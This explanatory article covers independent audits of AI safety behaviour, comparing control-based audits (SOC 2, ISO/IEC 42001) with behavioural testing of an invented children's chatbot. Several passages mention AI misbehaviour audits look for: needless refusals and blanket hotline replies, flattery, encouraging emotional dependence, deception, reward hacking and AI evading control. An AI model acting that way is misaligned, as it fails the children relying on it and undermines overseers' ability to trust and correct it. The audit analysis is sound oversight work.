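# Independent audits of AI safety behaviour: what they examine, how they gather evidence, and what they can publish

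## What an independent safety audit is and what it examines

In an independent safety audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, an outside party judges the system, and often the company behind it, against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Other fields have long had similar checks. Accountants audit the books of public companies, and laboratories test toys and electrical goods before they are sold. AI has had little that is comparable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models, found that up to the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, and that full audits of the kind it proposes did not yet exist.

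Legislators and companies have both acted since then. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require such audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that large frontier developers, which train the very largest models and take in more than $500 million a year, must hire an independent auditor annually from 1 January 2028. California's SB 1119, which the governor approved on 10 September 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a social relationship with a user. It gives operators of existing chatbots until 1 January 2029 to arrange a first child safety audit and requires another every two years, but exempts operators with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Two further California acts from the same week provide for a state register of AI auditors by that date, according to Xinhua's *California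 enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Also in September 2026, AI companies began to invite embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced one such arrangement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and a second, with the nonprofit METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

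The following example uses an invented company, chatbot and figures to show how an audit works. The company operates a chatbot with one million child accounts, and its one duty is to ensure that the chatbot refers any child who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This is a simplified version of a real duty in SB 1119, which requires operators to implement a documented crisis protocol that includes "a clear referral to an appropriate crisis service". Unlike the real duty, the invented one applies to every conversation.

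### The parts of an audit

An audit has criteria, evidence, a conclusion and a report. The criteria are the rules the auditor judges against, which may be a law, a published standard or a promise the company has made. For the invented chatbot, the only criterion is the referral duty. The evidence might include the operator's written protocol, planned test conversations, a sample of real ones and interviews with staff. The auditor may conclude that the operator meets the duty, that it does not, or that the evidence is insufficient to decide. The report gives the conclusion, the reasons for it, and the audit's scope and method. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, since an update the following week can make it false.

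An evaluation can measure behaviour without judging whether it is acceptable. Suppose a team sends the invented chatbot 500 messages in the voice of a distressed child, and the chatbot gives a referral in 480 cases, or 96 per cent (these numbers are also invented). Judging whether that rate is acceptable requires a criterion, which testing cannot supply. The 20 misses all breach the invented duty, which has no exceptions, but they might not breach a rule that required only reasonable precautions.

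Much of the new embedded work is closer to evaluation than to audit in this sense. The research organisation Transluce has agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff work on site at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the way the score works). A favourable result would mean that OpenAI's tests are good at finding those faults, but it would not show how ChatGPT answers a child in distress. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

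A certification is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a standard. A certifier usually issues it after an audit or a series of tests, and the public sees only the mark. Brundage and colleagues give the example of UL, an American testing organisation whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Marks differ in how much outside checking they require. European rules let manufacturers of many goods declare conformity themselves, based on tests and technical files they must keep, and require an accredited outside body only where the risk is high. An audit can also end in a report instead of a mark, as under SB 1119, where the auditor's report must describe any material deviations from the law.

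Developers commonly publish their own safety report, called a "system card", with a new model. SB 1119 also relies on documents that the operator writes: a risk assessment before each new or substantially modified chatbot goes live and, if children may use it, a public child safety policy. These documents are claims by an interested party. An auditor can check them, but the check is only as useful as the claim. Brundage and colleagues want audits to use outside standards as well as the company's promises, because an auditor could confirm a statement such as "we thought about safety before deploying this system" and learn almost nothing.

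### Who audits, and what they audit

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the company. In a first-party audit, the company examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as a school district might examine the invented chatbot before buying it for its pupils. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the company nor a customer. Outsiders have less of a stake in the result than employees do, but they also see much less unless the company gives them access. Most of the current argument over AI audits is about how to find examiners with both access and independence.

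Requiring only that an auditor be neither the company it examines nor that company's customer is a weak test of independence. OpenAI and Anthropic technically passed it when they assessed each other's systems, although they are competitors. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations set a stricter standard in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter under which no frontier AI company may own or govern an embedded evaluator.

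An audit also needs to be clear about what it examines, because "the AI" can mean a model, a product or an organisation. A model is the trained network that turns input into output. A product is what the user interacts with, which includes the model, the operator's standing instructions to it, filters on incoming and outgoing text, stored memories, age checks and the screen. The organisation is behind both, and its staff decide what to release and who repairs it.

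Any of these can fail while the others look sound. Suppose the model behind the invented chatbot gives a crisis referral every time a tester tests the model on its own. The operator then adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the word "suicide", so a distressed child sees an error message instead of the referral. Or suppose the product works on the day of the audit, but a month later an engineer changes the filter without rerunning the crisis tests, because nobody is responsible for rerunning them.

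Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the auditor's side of this problem, in which an auditor wrongly treats a correct finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They describe several ways this can happen. A company runs many versions of a model at once, so an auditor may examine the flagship while a riskier variant serves other customers. Operators change filters, tools and the rules for which model handles a conversation, sometimes by time of day. A model that refuses a harmful request in a simple chat may still contribute to harm when software chains many of its answers together.

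They propose treating the whole company as the main unit of analysis, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. The case for this is strong for model theft, because an intruder could copy the model from a research server even if the public product is well defended. The case is less complete for behaviour towards users. Good governance makes a referral more likely, but the child receives it from the product, so someone still has to examine the product.

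There is another gap when one company trains the model and another offers it to the public. Brundage and colleagues' proposal excludes companies that only deploy other people's models, though they say an audit of such a company would be fully credible only if the underlying model had been audited too. Illinois also places its duty on developers. SB 1119 places its duties on operators and does not require a separate developer to submit to an audit. If the operator of the invented chatbot rents its model, its auditor may find that referrals fail but be unable to find out why.

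### The behaviours an audit would examine

Two documents together provide most of a working list of what an audit examines. One is section 21812(d) of SB 1119, which applies when an operator lets anyone under 18 use a companion chatbot. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must extend the subdivision's protections to everyone. The subdivision covers crisis response, usage reminders, default settings, notices that the user is talking to an AI, a usable interface and a channel for reporting incidents. It also names fourteen kinds of conduct that the operator must take "reasonable measures" to prevent, including encouraging self-harm and soliciting gifts as a condition of continuing the relationship.

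The other document is the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who sort risks into four categories:

- **Intentional misuse:** people using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour:** an AI system acting in ways that neither its developer nor its users intended, with serious consequences.
- **Information security:** theft of or tampering with models and data, including risks to users' privacy.
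- **Emergent social phenomena:** harms that grow out of the interaction between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence, AI-induced psychosis and the facilitation of self-harm.

The table compares nine behaviours that matter to users against both. In the last row, "agent" means an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software itself.

| Behaviour | SB 1119, for child users | Category in Brundage and colleagues |
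| --- | --- | --- |
| Response to a user in crisis | Refer the child to a crisis service; if a threat is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or give direct access to a helpline | Emergent social phenomena |
| Encouragement of dependence | Prevent the chatbot from encouraging reliance on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or simulating romantic interest | Emergent social phenomena |
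| Flattery | Prevent excessive praise | Not named |
| Honesty about being an AI | Give periodic notices; prevent claims to be human, conscious or capable of emotion | Not named |
| Sexual content with minors | Prevent obscene matter and sexual abuse material | Intentional misuse, where a person sets out to produce abuse material |
| Handling of personal information | Keep long-term memory off by default; a neighbouring section bars selling children's data and targeting advertisements from their chats | Information security |
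| Help with dangerous requests | Prevent encouragement of self-harm, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating and harm to others | Intentional misuse |
| Needless refusals | No duty | Not named |
| An agent's actions beyond its task | No duty | Unintended system behaviour |

SB 1119 covers only children and one type of product, but its prohibitions are detailed enough to apply to single phrases. The four categories cover every user, as well as models that a company runs only internally, but they exclude less severe harms. Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered everything except incidents that did not involve frontier AI and incidents without very significant harm, such as made-up citations in a book on machine learning. They would probably also exclude a chatbot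 that flatters one child. SB 1119, for its part, has no provision on stolen models or on help with a cyberattack.

Neither covers needless refusals. This matters for the invented chatbot because the easiest way to meet a referral duty is to answer every gloomy remark with a hotline number and end the conversation. A child who wanted to talk about a dead pet would get the same reply as a child in danger, and the operator would still meet the duty. SB 1119 makes clear that its list of forbidden conduct doesn't stop a chatbot from giving children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. But this only permits such answers, so an operator whose chatbot refuses to discuss bullying breaks no rule in the subdivision. An auditor who wants to judge over-caution must take the criterion from somewhere else, most likely the operator's own promises about its product.

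Laws on frontier AI leave a larger gap. When Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with existing rules, they found emergent social phenomena absent from California's earlier frontier law, SB 53, and from New York's RAISE Act, and only partly present in company policies and the European Union's code of practice. Illinois's framework similarly centres on catastrophic risk, which Levi and colleagues explain as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or badly injures over 50 people, or that causes property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or an AI evading control. If the invented chatbot failed a hypothetical sixty children in separate conversations and every one of them came to serious harm, none of it would count as catastrophic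 risk in Illinois. An annual audit there could be thorough and favourable without examining the behaviour that most users would call safety.

### Plain rules and matters of judgement

Some of these criteria take little judgment to check. The default settings in SB 1119 limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and keep push notifications off. An auditor can check these settings with a test account and a clock.

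The crisis referral is nearly as easy to check, because a reply either contains one or does not. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which of the child's messages trigger the duty to refer. "I want to kill myself" does, "I wish I could just disappear" might, and a line from a song might not. The auditor has to settle this before anyone can compute a failure rate. The actual statute adds the words "timely" and "clear", so a strict reader could fail a hotline number that appears at the bottom of a long reply or arrives after ten more exchanges.

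The ban on claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" can also be hard to apply to ordinary chatbot prose. A chatbot that calls itself human clearly violates it. "I'm so happy you told me that" is harder to judge, because people write it to each other without claiming to be conscious, but a ten-year-old may believe the chatbot really is happy.

SB 1119 prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" but sets no threshold for it. Few people would object if a chatbot called a child's poem lovely, and most would object if it called the child the most gifted writer it had ever met, but careful graders will disagree about many replies in between. For disordered eating, the statute refers to widely adopted clinical standards, but there is no such standard for flattery. An auditor can write a scoring rule, have several people grade the same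 replies and report how often they agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. This makes the judgement visible and repeatable, but it cannot show that the scoring rule draws the line where the legislature intended.

The operator's duty is to take reasonable measures, so one gushing reply does not by itself prove a violation. The auditor must also judge what the operator did to prevent such replies and whether that was enough, and the statute gives no failure rate at which measures stop being reasonable. The audit it prescribes assesses internal controls, processes and systems, which makes it even easier for an auditor to leave the replies unread.

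Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors drift, often without intending to, towards what is easiest to assess and away from what matters most to the risk. The session timer may be an example, because a chatbot can observe the one-hour limit exactly and still spend the hour encouraging a lonely teenager to rely on it for company. An auditor short of time will be tempted to test the timer thoroughly and sample few conversations, since findings about flattery or dependence are harder to defend than findings about a timer. Operators also have a financial reason to dispute such findings, because prosecutors may seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation of SB 1119 and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

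## Evidence from controls: how security audits work and what they miss in AI behaviour

A security auditor visiting the operator of the invented chatbot would spend most of the time on the operator's controls, the procedures and technical measures meant to prevent or detect a failure. In a control-based audit, the auditor checks whether the controls are suitably designed and whether staff operate them as described. SB 1119 and the Illinois audit law are partly based on this method, and firms that already use it have begun to sell AI audits.

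Two schemes are especially common. In SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), a licensed accountant examines a service company's controls under criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that meets ISO/IEC 27001 receives a certificate, whereas SOC 2 produces a report that the company shares with current and prospective customers, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains.

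### How a SOC 2 examination works

The managers of the company being examined first write a description of the system, which covers the service, the software, people and data behind it, and the controls. They also sign an assertion. In a Type 2 examination, according to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), they assert that the description matches the system as designed and implemented, that the controls were suitably designed, and that the controls operated effectively throughout a stated period. The auditor then gives an opinion on the same three points.

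In SOC 1, a related report on controls that affect customers' financial statements, the company states the purposes of its controls as "control objectives". The SOC 2 equivalent is "service commitments and system requirements", which are the company's promises to its customers and what the system must do to keep them. The auditor judges the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A report need not cover all five. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024), a report on a British IT company, covers only controls relevant to security, for the period from 1 August 2023 to 31 July 2024.

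These choices can determine in advance whether an audit considers a behaviour at all. Suppose the invented operator has promised its customers encrypted storage and very little downtime, and nothing about distressed children. An accountant could examine the controls over encryption and downtime for a year and issue a clean report without considering the crisis referral. The operator could bring the referral into the audit by making it a service commitment, probably under processing integrity, which covers whether a system does its work completely, accurately and on time. Even then, the accountant's opinion would cover only the controls over referrals.

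Suppose one such control requires a second engineer to complete a safety review before anyone releases a change to the chatbot. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines the design of the controls on a single date, which here means reading the review procedure and judging whether it would catch a fault if everyone followed it. If the review form has a box for the crisis-test result but no rule about what result is good enough, the reviewer can write that the chatbot missed 20 referrals in 500 and still sign. A careful auditor would object to the missing rule, but a less careful one would note only that the operator has a form and that people sign it.

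For a Type 2 report, the auditor also examines whether the controls worked over a period, typically six or 12 months, according to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a guide by an audit firm. Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a sample from a compliance vendor, lists four ways to gather evidence: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. The auditor of the invented chatbot might ask the release manager how reviews work, watch one, read the records of past reviews, and repeat a reviewer's checks on a change already released. Inquiry is the weakest method, since staff tend to describe a procedure as it ought to be. Re-performance comes closest to a behavioural test, because an auditor who repeats a whole review has to run the crisis tests too.

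Auditors do not read every record. Suppose the operator released 2,000 changes during the year. The auditor first needs a complete list of them, and should take it from the release log, because a list from the review system would omit any changes that nobody reviewed. The auditor then draws a sample and checks, for each change in it, that a second engineer signed the review before the release and attached the test results.

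A record that fails the check is an exception. According to Strike Graph's *Demystifying the SOC 2 report*, the auditor lists exceptions with the test results, and management may respond to them in a separate section. The auditor may still conclude that the controls met their purpose if another control would have caught the same fault. If not, the auditor can qualify the opinion, meaning that the controls worked except in a named respect, or give an adverse opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion, and the AICPA's *Illustrative Service Auditor’s Report for a Type 2 Examination* provides model text for this.

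Clean opinions also come with conditions. The one in Bright Defense's sample holds only if the company's suppliers and customers have complementary controls in place. For an operator that rents its model, management chooses whether the description and tests cover the supplier's controls (the inclusive method) or exclude them (the carve-out method). Under the carve-out method, a clean report on the invented operator could rest on the assumption that the developer tests each new model for crisis responses, which nobody on the engagement has checked. The children's parents would probably not see this condition, since SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know the system well (a shorter public version, SOC 3, also exists).

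All of this depends on the auditor doing the work. According to a notice on AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page, the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* reports a warning from accountants that the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. Neither source shows how common bad SOC 2 reports are, but a legislature that relies on the accountants' method for AI would face the same problem.

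### What a clean sample of 25 shows

Suppose the auditor draws 25 of the invented operator's 2,000 releases at random and finds that every one had a proper safety review. If a share p of all releases lacked one, the chance of drawing 25 clean records would be about (1 − p)^25. To find the highest lapse rate that the sample leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^25 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) ≈ 0.113, or 11.3%.

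If about 225 of the year's changes had gone out without a proper review, an auditor would still draw a clean sample one time in twenty. At a lower rate of 5% (100 changes), the sample would be clean 28% of the time.

Larger samples narrow the range slowly. The auditor would need 59 clean records to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. A single exception among the 25 records would raise the limit to 17.6%.

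The formula works only if the auditor picks the records at random, not if the operator chooses which 25 to hand over. It also gives every lapse equal weight. Lapses probably cluster in emergencies, when an engineer rushes out a fix at night, and those changes are also the most likely to break something. An auditor who suspects this can sample emergency releases separately, which may be more useful than checking another hundred routine records.

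The bigger problem is that 11.3% is a limit on missing reviews, not on the share of distressed children who get no referral. That share could be very high even if every review was done, or zero even if some were skipped. If the auditor read all 2,000 records and found every review in order, the lapse rate would be exactly zero, but the auditor would still not know what the chatbot tells a child. Perhaps the reviewers always test with "I want to kill myself", and the chatbot always answers with a helpline number. A child who writes "I wish I could just disappear" might get a cheerful reply about magic tricks and no referral.

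### ISO certificates and the AI management standard

ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to set up a management system in which leaders assign responsibilities, staff assess information-security risks and decide how to treat each one, and internal auditors and managers check the results. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls. The organisation must write a "statement of applicability" that lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out any of those in the annex.

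An outside certification body then audits the company in two stages. Its auditors read the documents first, then examine practice through interviews, records and samples. The company must correct any major nonconformity, or failure to meet the standard, before it can be certified. Certificates normally run for three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year. Unlike a SOC 2 report, the certificate does not list what the auditors tested or how many exceptions they found.

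ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same structure to managing AI. Besides assessing risks to its own objectives, an organisation must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, a requirement with no equivalent in ISO/IEC 27001. An annex adds 38 reference controls covering areas such as data, the system's life cycle, information for users and relations with suppliers. This benefits the invented chatbot's users, because a certification auditor can ask for the impact assessment and could report a problem if it left out children in crisis.

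However, the standard sets no required level of model behaviour. One control covers verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose, but the organisation chooses the measures and criteria. The invented operator could decide that 95% of crisis tests must produce a referral, achieve 96% and satisfy that control, even though each of the 20 misses in 500 tests breaches its duty. Sensiba makes the same point about AI agents, saying that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI but does not measure whether a given agent's safeguards work. The firm has a reason to stress this gap because it sells audits under another scheme that includes tests of safeguards, but its description is correct.

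ISO/IEC 42001 has to cover medical chatbots, spam filters and warehouse robots. No single failure rate would suit them all, so it makes sense for the standard to let sector rules or laws set the limits. But a school or parent could mistake the certificate for a judgement on the chatbot, when it covers only how the company manages its AI.

### Controls and behaviour compared

The table sets control evidence beside behavioural evidence, using the invented chatbot for its examples.

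| | Control evidence | Behavioural evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object examined | The operator's procedures, settings and records | The chatbot's replies |
| Pass criterion | The control is suitably designed, and staff operated it as described | The reply meets a scoring rule, such as containing a crisis referral |
| Repeatability | High: another auditor reading the same 25 records should reach nearly the same result | Lower: the same message can produce a different reply, and graders can disagree |
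| Sampling unit | One occasion on which the control should have operated, such as one release | One conversation |
| Effect of an update | The evidence stays relevant as long as the procedure also applies to the new version | The result describes the old version until someone repeats the test |
| Typical false comfort | Every change had a safety review, but the reviews missed the fault | The chatbot passed, but real children write differently from the testers |

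Controls cover matters that test conversations cannot reveal, such as who may switch off the crisis filter, whether a second person has to agree, and who can stop a launch if a test fails the evening before. Test conversations also cannot show whether an operator meets some of its legal duties. For example, under SB 1119, an operator that has notified a parent of an imminent threat of suicide must keep for at least three years, in a form it can export, any record of the child's conversations that indicates risk of self-harm.

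Evidence about controls also stays useful for longer. The invented chatbot changes 2,000 times a year, or more than five times a day. A test result describes only one version, but proof that engineers run the crisis tests before every release is also some evidence about next month's versions. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the tests are, which an auditor can judge only by looking at behaviour.

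Security audits also include technical testing, so they differ from behavioural tests in emphasis. Many companies commission penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system as an intruder would, and give the results to their auditors. An auditor may also try to log in with a former employee's account. Most security controls work the same way each time. A locked account stays locked unless someone changes it, so one login attempt is strong evidence. But a chatbot's reply varies with the wording of the message, the conversation before it and chance, so one good reply is only weak evidence of how the chatbot usually behaves.

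Accountants have started to combine the two methods. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) on what they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the review pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical tests of AI agents and quarterly retesting. Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI assurance, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave while assurance professionals know how to examine governance and controls, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess a whole system. This seems right, and it is a reason not to give the entire job to either profession. The joint review is also aimed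 at business risks, such as an agent leaking a client's files, and it's less clear that tests built around such risks would include a case where the user is a suicidal ten-year-old.

SOC 2 is under revision. The AICPA has opened a consultation on the Trust Services Criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), with comments due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate proposal concerns the rules for management's description (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the revised Trust Services Criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. They could do so by requiring controls over how a company uses AI, without setting any standard for what a model may do. Accountants can already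 give assurance on either the governance of an AI system or how it functions, as Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* points out, but they have no comprehensive framework for deciding what to measure.

### How much testing SB 1119 requires of the auditor

Under SB 1119's definition, the auditor in a child safety audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that a chatbot needs to comply with the act. The law firm Cooley explains that in Illinois, the auditor must evaluate whether a large frontier developer has substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls and governance. Desai reports that a September 2026 White House accord with AI companies also calls for outsiders to assess whether internal controls work.

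The auditor's report under SB 1119 must contain:

- a description of the policies and practices meant to ensure that the operator meets each requirement;
- a description of the mitigations adopted against risks of harm to children, with documentation of the testing of their efficacy;
- descriptions of the controls, policies and practices for the child-protection duties and for the limits on data use and advertising;
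- any material deviations from the law, with an explanation;
- a detailed assessment of the internal controls, including which senior staff are responsible for them and what power they have.

The legislature enacted two versions of the section on audits, both of which include these five items. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, which creates California's register of AI auditors. The governor signed it in September, and if it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as California acts normally do, the shorter version will apply. Only the longer version requires the report to include a list of the people who worked on the audit, the auditor's conflicts of interest and procedures for managing them, the audit's methodology, and the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury.

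AB 1405 fills some of the gap by requiring a registered auditor's report to include the audit's scope, its results and the documents needed to show their basis, measures to address each deficiency where appropriate, and the audit's limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Licensed accountants are treated as meeting these rules if their report covers the required subject matter and they follow their profession's standards, including the AICPA's standards for this kind of work.

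The dispute over behavioural testing is mainly about the second item in the list above. The auditor must document "the testing that was performed to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations", but the text in GovBuddy does not specify who must do that testing.

On a narrow reading, the operator does the testing. It must already carry out a risk assessment that summarises its evaluations of possible harms, and it may rely solely on public benchmarks (standard test sets) if it justifies doing so. The words "was performed" fit tests done before the auditor arrived. The right of access also supports this reading, because it covers "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit and does not mention the model, test accounts or conversations. The report as a whole must describe whether the operator has "established and adhered to policies and practices". An auditor of the invented chatbot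 could therefore, without ever sending it a message, attach the operator's own record of 480 referrals in 500 tests and check that the crisis protocol exists and that staff follow it.

The drafting history gives this reading some support. In April 2026, the bill would have had the Attorney General set procedures for assessing compliance and requirements for auditors' reports, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The bill still provided for audit regulations in July, according to an Assembly committee analysis, but the final text does not. An earlier draft of AB 1405 defined a covered audit as any audit of an AI system or model that state law requires from an independent third party. The final definition refers to "internal controls, processes, or systems", much as SB 1119 does. An operator could argue that the legislature could have provided for detailed audit methods but left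 them out.

The word "systems" allows a broader reading. The crisis filter is a system implemented for a chatbot, and so, arguably, is the model that writes the referral. Assessing a filter normally involves running inputs through it. The auditor must also report material deviations "from the requirements of this chapter", which is a wider duty than reporting deviations from the operator's policies. One of those requirements is timely support with a clear referral to a crisis service. Routinely failing to give that referral is presumably a material deviation, and an auditor who has read only policies could easily miss it.

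The timing of audits also supports the broad reading. An operator needs an audit every two years, and another before it releases a substantial modification if its risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The modification may change only the chatbot and leave the operator's procedures as they were at the previous audit. An audit confined to procedures would then have little new to examine, even though the legislature specifically required an audit at that point.

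The narrow reading of who must run the tests is the stronger one. Neither version of the section requires the auditor to talk to the chatbot at all, so an operator that wanted a paper audit could defend one. But the narrow reading does not justify accepting the operator's results unexamined, because the auditor has to give a detailed assessment of the controls, and that is hard to do without judging the quality of the tests behind them. For the invented chatbot, this would mean reading the 500 test messages as well as the score, and checking whether all of them used the word "suicide".

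The case for the broad reading is stronger when an auditor wants to report that there were no material deviations. That claim covers what happened to children as well as what staff wrote down, so the auditor needs evidence of both. The auditor could rerun 50 of the operator's tests, write 100 new ones in the words that children use, and compare the results (these numbers are invented). An auditor who does none of this can still complete the report, but AB 1405's rule on limitations should then require a statement that no independent party tested the chatbot's replies. It is less certain whether an accountant who relies on the profession's own standards must include that statement.

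## Evidence from tests: examining the product as a user meets it

In a behavioural test, the auditor gives an AI system a prepared conversation or task and scores the response against a rule. The failure rate is the share of conversations in which the system broke the rule. This rate is easy to produce but harder to interpret, because it depends on the rule, the conversations, the version of the product and the grader.

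### Turning a duty into a pass rule

The invented operator's referral duty is too vague to grade transcripts against because it doesn't specify what counts as a referral or how soon it must come. An auditor might pass a conversation only if, within two replies of the first message that expresses suicidal thoughts, the child's screen shows the name of a crisis service in the child's country and a way to reach it. Under this rule, a conversation would fail if the product only told the child "Please talk to an adult you trust" or only gave a child in Ireland an American helpline number.

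Clinicians who treat children can decide which test messages trigger the rule by labelling each one as a trigger, not a trigger or unclear, and the auditor can report results for the unclear messages separately. The clinicians should finish labelling before the first test, because an operator that has seen the failures has a strong incentive to argue that an ambiguous message did not express suicidal thoughts.

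The auditor should run a second set of conversations that contain no trigger, such as one with a child writing a school essay on suicide prevention, to count needless referrals.

### Writing the scenarios

Each scenario describes a child, a situation and the course of a conversation. The auditor would vary at least the child's age, the language and the point at which warning signs appear. A nine-year-old may type three words at a time, and a sixteen-year-old may mention the most serious part as a joke. Auditors are rarely experts in how young people express themselves, but they can bring in people who are. For Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), researchers worked with psychiatrists and held more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps, covering 13 conditions that affect young people. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable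 Users* (2026) uses five stages of rising risk and notes that earlier work on companion apps did not cover the move from thinking about suicide to planning it.

Three age groups, two languages and three conversation lengths make 18 combinations, so 50 scenarios would give an average of fewer than three for each. Such a test could support a claim about the chatbot as a whole, but it would give little support for a claim about how the chatbot responds to nine-year-olds who write in Spanish.

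The auditor also needs a way to play the child's side of the conversation. A fixed script sends every version of the chatbot the same messages, which makes results easy to compare, but by the tenth message the script may no longer fit what the chatbot has said. A second AI model can play the child and react to each reply. This is more natural, though no two runs are the same. Human testers can play the child best, but they are the slowest option. With any of these methods, the auditor should run each scenario several times because the chatbot's replies vary by chance.

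### Long conversations and the real app

The simplest test sends one message and grades the reply, and chatbots tend to do well on it. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that leading chatbots often gave appropriate, scripted answers to clear mental health prompts but did much worse in longer conversations of the kind teenagers have. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer that discusses the assessment, the chatbots handled messages one by one and missed warning signs that emerged gradually. For example, a child may mention not sleeping, then giving away a favourite game, then a fight at home, and none of these messages alone would trigger a safety response.

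How often a chatbot suggests outside help also changes as a conversation gets longer. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, studied how two versions of ChatGPT respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, using 56 conversations of 20 turns each. In the app, the older ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often after that. ChatGPT-5 rarely suggested it at first but did so more often as the conversation went on. Their overall rates were similar. A test of opening messages would therefore have favoured the older model, and an average over whole conversations would have shown little difference. But the newer model's pattern is surely better for someone whose condition is getting worse.

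Most researchers test through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text straight to a model. This is fast and cheap, but it leaves out most of what the app adds, including any router that chooses which model answers. An API test of the invented chatbot would miss a filter in the app that blocks every referral.

Developers' own results often have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its main safety tests without system-level safeguards to check the model's underlying behaviour. The resulting scores therefore do not describe ChatGPT as a teenager uses it, although OpenAI did run its tests for users under 18 with the age-specific protections on.

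Kirgis and colleagues measured the difference by running the same 14 opening prompts through the app and the API. In the app, ChatGPT-4o referred the simulated user to help 40 times as often as it did through the API, and it showed about half as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, with the app doing somewhat worse. An auditor therefore cannot test the API and apply a standard correction. The study is small and covers one company, but it is enough reason to expect anyone who uses API results as evidence about an app to show that the results carry over.

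### Grading, and checking the grader

A thousand long conversations are too many for a few clinicians to read, so auditors usually have an AI model grade them. The AI grader makes mistakes, but human graders also disagree with each other. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants scored every reply, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.41 (1 would be perfect agreement). Each assistant agreed more closely with the AI grader than with the other assistant. This suggests that the AI grader was no worse than a third assistant, but agreement doesn't show that any of the scores were right. The assistants were students, and an auditor testing replies to suicidal children would want to compare the AI grader's scores with those of clinicians.

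Simple agreement is a poor way to check a grader when failures are rare. If the chatbot fails in 12 conversations out of 1,000, a grader that passes everything agrees with the clinicians 98.8% of the time. The auditor needs to measure both the share of real failures that the grader catches and the share of good conversations that it wrongly fails.

Suppose the grader catches 75% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good conversations (invented figures, like the rest of this example). It would catch 9 of the 12 failures and raise about 10 false alarms among the other 988 conversations. The auditor would see 19 failures, or 1.9%, when the true rate is 1.2%. If the two error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them:

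true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate) = (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.75 − 0.01) ≈ 0.012

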